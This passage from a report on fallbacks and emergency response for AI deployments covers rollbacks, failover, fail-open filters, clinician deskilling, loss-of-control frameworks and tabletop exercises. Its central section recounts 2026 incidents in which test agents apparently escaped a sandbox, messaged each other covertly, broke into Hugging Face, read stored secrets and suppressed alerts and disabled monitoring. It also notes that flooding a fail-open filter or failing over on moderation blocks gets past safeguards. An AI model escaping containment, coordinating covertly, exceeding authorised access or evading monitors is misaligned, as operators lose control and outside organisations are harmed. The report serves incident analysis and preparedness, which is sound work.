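A *rollback* returns software or a model to an earlier version, which has a track record. It is often the right choice. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering and restored the previous version.

However, the earlier version lacks the repairs engineers have made since. If a company trained the new model to resist a trick that fooled the old one, going back to the old model brings back the weakness. Safeguards built for the new model may also work poorly on the old one. A filter trained to spot harmful answers in the new model's writing style may miss some of the old model's, and an alarm set for the new model's normal behaviour may go off constantly or hardly ever. Both problems are plausible given how filters work, but the argument isn't based on a recorded accident with an AI model.

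A well-documented accident with conventional software happened on 1 August 2012, when the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new code that its technicians had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old trading function that the firm had stopped using years before. That function should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that kept count. A signal meant for the new code activated the old function, and it sent orders without stopping.

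Knight's staff responded by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, this made matters worse, because the signal now activated the old function on those servers too. The firm lost more than $460 million on trades made in about 45 minutes.

The staff had reasonably suspected the newest change, but they needed to know what the old version would do with the orders now coming in. A team can test this before a release, when there is time. For an AI model, the same test would run the old version with the current filters, tools and instructions rather than its original ones.

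### Switching to another model or provider

Many applications send requests to a model that another company runs. If that model is down or overloaded, software called a gateway can send the request to a backup model instead. OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to many providers, documents such a feature. The developer lists several models in order, and the service tries the next one if the first is unavailable, has reached its usage limit or refuses to reply because of content moderation.

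Unlike an outage, the last of these triggers, a moderation block, may mean that a safeguard is working. If a developer treats the block as an error, the request goes to another model, which may be less strict. This can be reasonable, because filters also block harmless requests. But a developer who only wants protection against breakdowns should leave moderation blocks out of the list of triggers.

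Switching to a backup model may remove safeguards even when there is a good reason to switch. The developer may have written and tested the instructions for the original model, and the backup may follow them less reliably. Each provider also monitors only its own traffic for misuse, so if somebody spreads an attack over two providers, each sees only part of it. The logs end up in two places, perhaps in different formats. These risks are again inferred by reasoning, and a developer can check some of them by running the usual safety tests on the backup. People can also make the switch by hand, as Hugging Face did when responding to an attack in July 2026.

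Overload is better documented. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, describes an outage of Amazon's shopping website around 2001. Amazon had started to show each product's delivery speed, which came from a supply chain database that could not keep up with the website's traffic. Engineers therefore added a cache to each web server to store recent answers, so most requests did not reach the database. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly.

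This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server queried the database at once and locked it up. The web servers waited for the database and could not load any pages. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database, so they stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery speeds.

The cache had been protecting the database, so a fallback that bypassed it removed that protection when load was highest. Switching to backup models could cause a similar cascade. If a large provider fails and thousands of applications switch to the same second provider within a minute, the second may fail too, including for customers who had always used it. A developer who tests the switch alone, when traffic is low, will not see this failure.

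### When a content filter stops working

A *content filter* is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks what users send to the main model and what the main model sends back. When the filter crashes or takes too long to respond, a system that *fails open* lets requests through unchecked, while one that *fails closed* blocks them until the filter works again.

Neither failing open nor failing closed is always the safe choice. At Fukushima, valves that failed closed made it harder to restore the reactor's cooling. An AI system that fails closed when its filter stops working could cut off a nurse looking up a dose. If it fails open, the nurse gets an answer, but so does anyone whose request the filter would have blocked.

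Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service has described a fail-open design. If the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the response carries an error message saying so. A customer's software can check for this message and withhold the response, but a customer who has never written that check may not notice that the filter is off. The documentation does not show whether this design has harmed anyone.

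Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that a working filter would stop it. While the filter is down, failing closed blocks 9,999 ordinary requests to stop that one. This is worthwhile only if the harmful request would do at least 9,999 times as much damage as blocking an ordinary one. It might easily do that much if the system is a model that could help someone design a weapon or an agent that can transfer money, but almost certainly not if it is a chatbot that recommends films.

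The estimate changes if someone can break the filter on purpose. An attacker who discovers that the system fails open can flood the filter with requests and send the harmful one while it is overloaded. The share of harmful requests during an outage is then no longer one in 10,000. If the system fails closed, the same flood would shut the service down for everyone, but for a dangerous capability this is usually the lesser harm.

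Operators can also set different fallbacks for different actions. For example, they could let an agent keep reading documents while the filter is down but block it from sending emails or making payments. They could also keep a cruder backup filter, such as a list of forbidden terms, which would miss a lot but would probably not fail for the same reason as the main one.

Waymo's remote check involved the same choice. The system failed closed: cars waited when no answer came, and the disruption grew with every car that stopped. The new instruction for regional power cuts deliberately makes the check fail open. This seems a sound way to make such a change, because the company decided on it in advance and for a defined condition. An operator who switches off a filter during an emergency because it is blocking too much has had no time to estimate the harm from leaving it on or turning it off,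 and may forget to switch it back on.

### Cutting the network connection

If an attacker has taken over an AI system, or an agent is doing something its operators did not authorise, the operators can isolate it by cutting its network connections. This stops it from reaching other systems, which may well be the most urgent need. But operators often watch and control the system through the same network, so cutting the connections may also stop them from receiving its logs or sending it commands. An agent that still has power could then keep working on whatever it can still reach, with nobody watching.

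Smith points out that Waymo's self-driving cars could not have received any remote assistance if the San Francisco power cut had also brought down all wireless communications. He did not know whether the company had a backup for the mobile networks.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 involved an automatic isolation, though not of an AI system. A mistaken command during maintenance disconnected the company's data centres from each other and from the internet. The servers that direct users' devices to Facebook's services were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a fault, because users then reach a healthy one, but that day every site lost contact and all the servers withdrew. The outage also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate it, so they had to go to the data centres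 in person. The services were down for about six hours.

Operators can give the monitoring and the stop command a separate connection, then test that both still work after cutting the main one. An attacker might use that connection too, so it should carry as little as possible, such as logs in one direction and a single command in the other.

### Handing the work to people

The final fallback depends on people still being able to do the work, which Bainbridge doubted in 1983. One of the few direct tests involving AI comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor moves a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Hospitals judge quality by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

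Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The examination date then determined whether the tool was on or off, so doctors continued to work both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

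The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole drop, then in about one examination in 17 the doctor found no adenoma but would have found one a few months earlier. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and were less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy with AI assistance. But they did not measure attention in their own study, and they lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking.

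The drop could have other explanations, because patients were not randomly assigned to the period before or after. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 is a harder problem. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have differed in ways that the records do not show, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, perhaps partly because chance had raised their earlier rates.

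The journal published several letters in response. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, worried that doctors using AI wait for the marks on the screen instead of searching systematically, and that trainees might never learn to search well. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a less alarming interpretation, that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for well-designed trials to test whether the effect is real.

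A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and were at 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

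The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. A modest loss would also fit both sets of results, although the two studies measured different things. After adjustment, the Polish study found that the odds of detection fell by between 11% and 47%, while the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

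The Polish situation is more relevant to a fallback, because an outage takes the AI away from people who were using it yesterday and expect to have it back tomorrow. They don't have months to recover their old habits. But the Polish study has serious limits, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills. Hospitals have reason to check their own detection rates without AI, but the evidence is too weak to justify giving up a tool that helps.

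A handover to human staff can also fail because there are too few of them. A company whose AI system answers 10,000 customers a day may have kept a team that can answer only 1,000. Handing all the customers to that team would fail in the same way as Waymo's remote checks, even if its staff were as skilled as ever.

### Is it better to have no fallback?

Amazon's engineers concluded from outages like the one in 2001 that they should almost never use fallbacks. Gabrielson defines "fallback" more narrowly than this report does, as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result. He distinguishes it from *failover*, which repeats the same action on another copy of the system.

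His main objection is that a fallback seldom runs. It is hard to test because engineers would have to reproduce the conditions of a real failure, often on many machines at once. A mistake in the code can stay hidden for years until a rare combination of events triggers it, and by then the people who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. The fallback must also be worse than the main method in some way, or the engineers would use it all the time. The system therefore switches to a worse and less familiar method just when other things are going wrong.

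Amazon prefers to make the main method more reliable. It also tries to deliver data before anyone needs it. For example, its cloud service sends login credentials to customers' machines in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so a short breakdown in the delivery system has no effect. When it needs two methods, Amazon runs both continuously and uses both results, so that a fault in either shows up during normal operation.

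This is a strong argument about keeping a website running, but it doesn't fully apply to safety. A web server that cannot answer can return an error message and let the customer try again. There is no equivalent for a car in the middle of a junction or a patient halfway through an examination. Most fallbacks in this section also have a different purpose from Amazon's. An operator who stops an agent or isolates it from the network gives up the service to prevent harm, and operators still need a way to stop an agent even if it becomes more reliable. Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary, such as having staff write flights on whiteboards when an airport's display boards fail, however badly that works.

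Amazon's example also has the usual bias towards failures, because nobody knows how many small breakdowns the same fallback had masked before it took down the warehouses.

Amazon recommends that if an organisation cannot do without a fallback, it should use it as often as possible in normal operation. This is probably Amazon's most useful advice for AI deployments. An operator could send a small share of everyday requests to the backup model with all the filters on, and would then discover a broken filter during a quiet period. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled periods in which doctors work without the AI.

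But the Polish study suggests that practice alone may not be enough. After the AI tool arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than most organisations would schedule, and their detection rate apparently fell anyway. If they had tracked that rate separately for days without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues also recommend, they might have noticed the drop within a few months.

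## How did responders act in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Stopping a test is one of the least disruptive fallbacks an AI company has, because no customer depends on the test. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a security alert from a test of AI agents and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

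Most of what outsiders know about the response comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. OpenAI has an interest in making its decisions look good, but its report includes several details that reflect badly on the company.

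### From the first sign to the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and switched off the safeguards used in its released products so the test would measure the models' full abilities. This left the isolation as the main barrier. OpenAI later found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when run with the instructions and software used with a released model.

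The agents got past the isolation by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used the service to leave messages for each other, which OpenAI had not intended.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the responders did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
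| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Traced an alert to the test, and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline on 5 July, preserved its storage and put a rebuilt version into use |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had allowed the tests to resume on 7 July |
| 11–17 July | Broke into Hugging Face, from 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
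| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July after an alert, and told Hugging Face of the link on 20 July |

OpenAI discovered its agents' link to the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer that might be a victim. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company so that it could revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

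### An alert with a ready explanation

The alert on 27 June was for scanning of the research network, which intruders often do to find other machines to attack. The responders did well at first, tracing the scanning to ExploitGym and finding that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was not required.

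OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons, but some are easy to guess. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a scan that would be alarming elsewhere looked normal. The agents were also supposedly isolated, and stopping the run would have meant losing some results.

But this explanation covered only where the activity came from. The agents' task was to attack targets inside the test, not to use a shared service to get into the rest of the network. The fire lieutenant in Klein's example left the house because the fire wasn't behaving like a kitchen fire. Similarly, the responders on 27 June needed to ask which of the agents' actions didn't belong in a hacking test, and they had already found at least one.

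Responders also lacked information that their colleagues had. Another team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access a month earlier. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or realise how significant it was. At least two groups had seen it by then, but nobody had combined their observations. Training responders to recognise the pattern would not have been enough, because they did not have all the cues.

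OpenAI's next chance to ask whether its own agents were involved came on 17 July, just after Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service less than two weeks earlier. This was weak evidence of a connection, because many organisations run agents and Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, but asking would have taken little effort. By the time the companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

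The weekend timing can't have helped, since on-call staff usually have fewer specialists to consult then, though OpenAI does not blame it. 27 June was a Saturday, and the service failed on the evening of Saturday 4 July, an American public holiday. The alert on 19 July came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. The attack on Hugging Face also took place largely over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

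### Did OpenAI ignore the signs?

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. California sued the company on 16 November and alleged that it had ignored obvious signs of its agents' escape in the weeks before the attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the signs as "ignored or missed".

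According to OpenAI, the responders on 27 June saw the sign, investigated it and judged it acceptable. "Missed" better describes the leaders who never heard about the messages. The difference matters for training because better alerts would help people who miss signs but do little for people who see them and find a reassuring explanation. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

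According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These reports do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what its staff did in the other cases. If staff usually stopped the agents quickly, the advice on 27 June was an unusual lapse. If they usually let the tests run and nothing bad followed, they could have learned to treat such alerts as harmless, as the AirAsia crew may have done after routine computer resets. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents, so outsiders cannot yet tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

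### Who could stop the tests?

OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that the run did not have to be stopped, but it does not say who made the decision. Its plans include clarifying who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart. This suggests that some of these powers were unclear in June.

The responders acted faster when the package service failed. They investigated on 5 July, found signs that someone had gained administrator access, and took the service offline the same day. Engineers routinely take broken servers offline, and it is usually clear whose job that is. Stopping a research project that seems to be working is probably a harder decision for someone on call, who may not know what the researchers would lose.

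On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents took full control of a server and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At least part of the delay arose because the alert concerned unusual use of internal accounts, and staff had to work out which activity was responsible before they could stop it.

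Stopping the test also did not stop the models everywhere. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work with the family of experimental models involved. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had found only after the earlier shutdowns. Someone with authority to stop a model therefore also needs an accurate list of where its copies are running.

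### What did OpenAI need to know before restarting?

On 5 July, the responders preserved the service's storage before rebuilding it, which kept evidence that a hurried shutdown might have destroyed. They also revoked the agents' credentials, removed a shared password from new tests and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The rebuilt service was online about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident.

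The repair seemed to work at first, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC.

The repair dealt with the weaknesses the responders knew about, but to restart safely they also needed to know whether the agents would keep looking for others. Some of the agents used an experimental model that had been trained while the message board and the accidental internet access were available. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, including searching the surrounding systems for unintended tools. Rebuilding a server removes what agents left on it but does not change what a model has learned. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had a similar problem when they apparently restored electric power while the original fault was still active.

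Because nobody can prove that a service has no undiscovered weaknesses, OpenAI could have assumed that this one had some and kept the tests switched off until a second, independent barrier was in place. The company has since announced two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work.

The responders also needed to know what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, a different experimental model found material that agents had left in the package service during the previous week's attack and used it to regain administrator access. If responders stop the original agents but leave such material in place, the next model to run there can use it to continue from where those agents stopped.

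OpenAI describes the incident as the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents, so the staff had no earlier accident to learn from, and it would be unfair to expect them to have foreseen all this. But by 5 July the responders knew that agents had created an unauthorised user and gained control of an internal service, which is much more serious than an ordinary outage. Resuming the tests two days later seems hasty even given what they knew then.

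### A new rule for doubtful cases

Under OpenAI's revised process, automated monitors examine models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests across the company and to end them automatically if nobody responds.

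This means responders now need a reason to continue, whereas in June they seem to have wanted one before stopping. The change suits a fallback that does little harm when used by mistake, as an unnecessary pause mainly wastes time and computing power.

However, the rule has a gap. The alert on 27 June was not false, because the agents were scanning the network, and the responders knew it. If staff call an alert false because "it's only the hacking test", the same thing could happen again. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. This should close the gap if staff have to escalate the listed behaviours even when they can explain them.

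OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the monitoring's developers now know what to look for, so catching this incident would be weak evidence that the system could handle a new kind. More importantly, an earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach.

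The rule also depends on working monitors. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent suppresses the alert, the 30 minutes never start. A monitor that stops reporting should probably count as an alert.

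People also have to feel free to raise concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers three researchers OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October, including two who had helped investigate the attack. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers, and that their former colleagues are now more afraid to speak. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, on-call staff who believe the researchers may be slower to interrupt an important project.

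### When a safeguard blocked the defenders

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out suspicious signals, flagged the intrusion. Responders then had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events and find out which passwords and keys the attackers had taken. The responders wanted AI models to do most of the reading because doing it by hand would have taken days.

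Hugging Face's responders first tried leading models hosted by other companies. To analyse the attack, they had to submit large amounts of real attack commands, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the team tried several models before switching.

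The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of days because AI did the analysis.

Because the team ran the fallback model themselves, they also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company, an advantage they had not been looking for. According to Wolf, they could also adapt an open model to security work and were not subject to another company's restrictions.

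What the responders gave up by running their own copy of a model has to be partly inferred. A hosted model comes with the provider's filters and misuse monitoring, and somebody else keeps it running. With their own copy, the responders had to decide who could use it, record what they did with it and check its answers. If the model missed a stolen password, the attackers might still have been able to use the password after the incident seemed to be over. An attacker can also plant text in a log to mislead a model that reads it. Because the intruders had reached several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, the responders would have needed to run the model on machines they were sure were clean.

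The exchange was probably a good one in this case, because the lost filters mainly prevent misuse and the users were defenders working on their own logs. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the change caused harm, but Hugging Face published no check of the model's accuracy.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model that they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident". This is sensible because a team under attack has little time to find out what a new model gets wrong. Preparing early also gives an organisation time to settle any objections to a particular model. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that the model Hugging Face used was Chinese, and some organisations may not permit that. Cost is another obstacle, since a small company may lack the machines and expertise that Hugging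 Face already had to run a large model.

Hugging Face said that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A filter that let through anyone who claimed to be a defender would be easy to fool. The problem was that the responders discovered the block during an emergency, when they could have found it months earlier by submitting an old attack log.

### Stopping the tests, and telling the victims

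Halting tests can also remove a safeguard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, halted external cyber evaluations in summer 2026 after its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. This was a reasonable way to protect outsiders while the company looked for the fault.

However, we can infer that the halt also paused a source of safety information about the newest models. OpenAI says it runs such tests to measure what its models can do and to decide which safeguards they need before release. A few weeks without results may matter little if no model is released or given wider access in that time, but the risk grows if development continues as usual. OpenAI faced the same trade-off when it kept ExploitGym disabled and declined to restart even its lower-risk cyber tests automatically.

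People outside the company also need to know what happened because they may need to restore their own safeguards. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link the same day OpenAI found it. OpenAI reportedly did not immediately tell Australia's government about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to International Business Times UK, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026.

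A company can be late to notify an affected organisation because it hasn't noticed its agents' access, or because it has noticed but waits to tell anyone. Nearly all of the delay in the Hugging Face case was of the first kind. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents, then less than a day to pass on the news. Searching old records faster shortens the first kind of delay. Shortening the second requires someone with the authority to warn outsiders before the investigation is complete. OpenAI's plan to clarify who coordinates notifications addresses only the second. In October, KJZZ reported that the company was still reviewing its agents' activity from recent months and notifying the organisations affected.

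## What could emergency procedures and drills for AI deployments contain?

OpenAI wrote its rule about pausing on doubtful alerts only after its agents had broken into another company. Researchers have proposed emergency procedures that organisations could prepare before an incident. Most are for governments or AI developers facing *loss of control*, in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system, and few give steps that an on-call engineer could follow. A company can fill part of this gap by writing a checklist for one ordinary failure and running a drill to test it.

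### Proposals for regaining control

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government write plans for specific AI threats, define the triggers that would activate them, and rehearse them regularly. A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write escalation protocols, practise them, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

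Other proposals cover the stages before and after the emergency. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate containment. China already has emergency guidelines for generative AI, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) want Chinese regulators to make developers commit in advance to particular safeguards that would apply if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They concentrate on prevention and monitoring, and compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

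The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a warning scale with five levels above a baseline of normal operation (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk*). At Level 1, researchers see worrying behaviour, such as deception or resistance to shutdown, only in controlled tests. At Level 2 it also appears in isolated incidents in real use, and at Level 3 in consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm or signs that a system is hiding what it does. At Level 5, controls have failed and corrections no longer work.

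This scale could help a government decide how worried to be, but it is less useful to an operator, who needs to know what to do about one system now. It mostly describes the state of the whole industry, which changes over months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) gives more attention to the response itself. He separates accidents from cases in which an AI system works against its operators. In an accident, several AI systems might react to each other faster than anyone can follow. He recommends *circuit breakers* for this, which are automatic devices that people install beforehand and can easily reset. He recommends *escalation* against an adversarial system, in which increasingly senior officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one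 in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

He also sorts containment measures by how much they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure more widely, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 means an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for a system about to disempower humanity, and he generally opposes triggering it automatically because a false alarm could do so much harm.

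Gruetzemacher is unusual in proposing to reduce the harm from containment in advance. A shutdown does less damage if a country has reserves of food and medicine and spare power supplies, and he expects its leaders to be more willing to order one in time. This matches the earlier decision rule, in which a ready replacement lowered the threshold for acting.

His framework shares a weakness with event-based procedures in nuclear plants. Responders must know whether the trouble is an accident or the work of an adversary before they can choose between a circuit breaker and escalation, but he leaves detection and verification to others. Because responders may not know for days, their first steps should suit both cases, for example by cutting off the system's ability to act in a way it cannot undo.

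Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to default to disconnection if they are themselves compromised. This is right for an agent that can move money, but Fukushima's condenser valves followed the same principle, with bad results. His examples of good circuit breakers include automatic disconnection from electricity grids and halts in stock trading. Automatic disconnections spread the Iberian blackout from plant to plant. In January 2016 China suspended its new stock market circuit breaker after four trading days, partly because traders seemed to be rushing to sell before it tripped. Circuit breakers are still worth having, but their designers need to choose the default separately for each one and check what happens if many trip at once.

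His advice on restarting is sounder. He wants responders to remove the threat before they lift containment, since otherwise they will be back where they started. He also wants them to restart systems in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis. OpenAI's responders did not fully do either when they resumed testing two days after their agents had taken over an internal service.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers policymakers another set of tools for preparing. Like the other frameworks, it seems not to have been put into practice, and no published exercise has measured whether people can carry out any of these frameworks.

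### What the exercises found

In the published exercises, participants instead considered what officials would want if a crisis began. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant of these, four runs of a RAND "Day After" exercise in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Across the four runs, 50 participants, including current and former officials and policy analysts, played the senior members of the US National Security Council.

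In the first half of the exercise, participants learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without anyone controlling them and were spreading through the world's computer systems.

Participants disagreed about the response mainly because they disagreed about the cause. They wanted to deter China by military means if it was behind the attack, but wanted its help in locking down networks if rogue agents were, and they thought it would be very hard to do both. They therefore looked for "no-regret" options that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The label fits the stronger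 defences, but isolating a data centre could harm patients if a hospital depends on it.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, how to switch off some without switching off all, or what the wider effects would be. They asked for shutdown switches, manual backups and a list of what to unplug first. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed to coordinate the response.

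These officials had noticed that their fallback could remove things people depend on, but the exercise could not show them how, because RAND had written the second half in advance and a reckless shutdown in the first half could not affect it. The results are a well-informed list of what officials think they lack, not evidence about what works. Smith and colleagues plan to give future participants ready-made playbooks to criticise, which would be a step towards testing a playbook.

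European officials reached similar conclusions about triggers. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials each time (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

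Other exercises have covered neighbouring problems:

- RAND ran ten more sessions with 119 participants on viruses designed with AI, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.
- The US cybersecurity agency CISA has held two exercises on AI security incidents with industry, as CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records. The first brought together more than 50 experts for four hours in June 2024, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024).
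- The Institute for Security and Technology simulated an ambiguous incident at an AI lab in April 2025. One participant, quoted in Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The exercise came ten months before the institute published its warning levels, so it did not test them.

All of these were discussions among officials and experts, which are useful for finding missing phone numbers and unclear powers. But nobody had to read a misleading dashboard, pick a switch and then find out what else it turned off, and most of the accidents described earlier went wrong at that stage.

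### What the law requires

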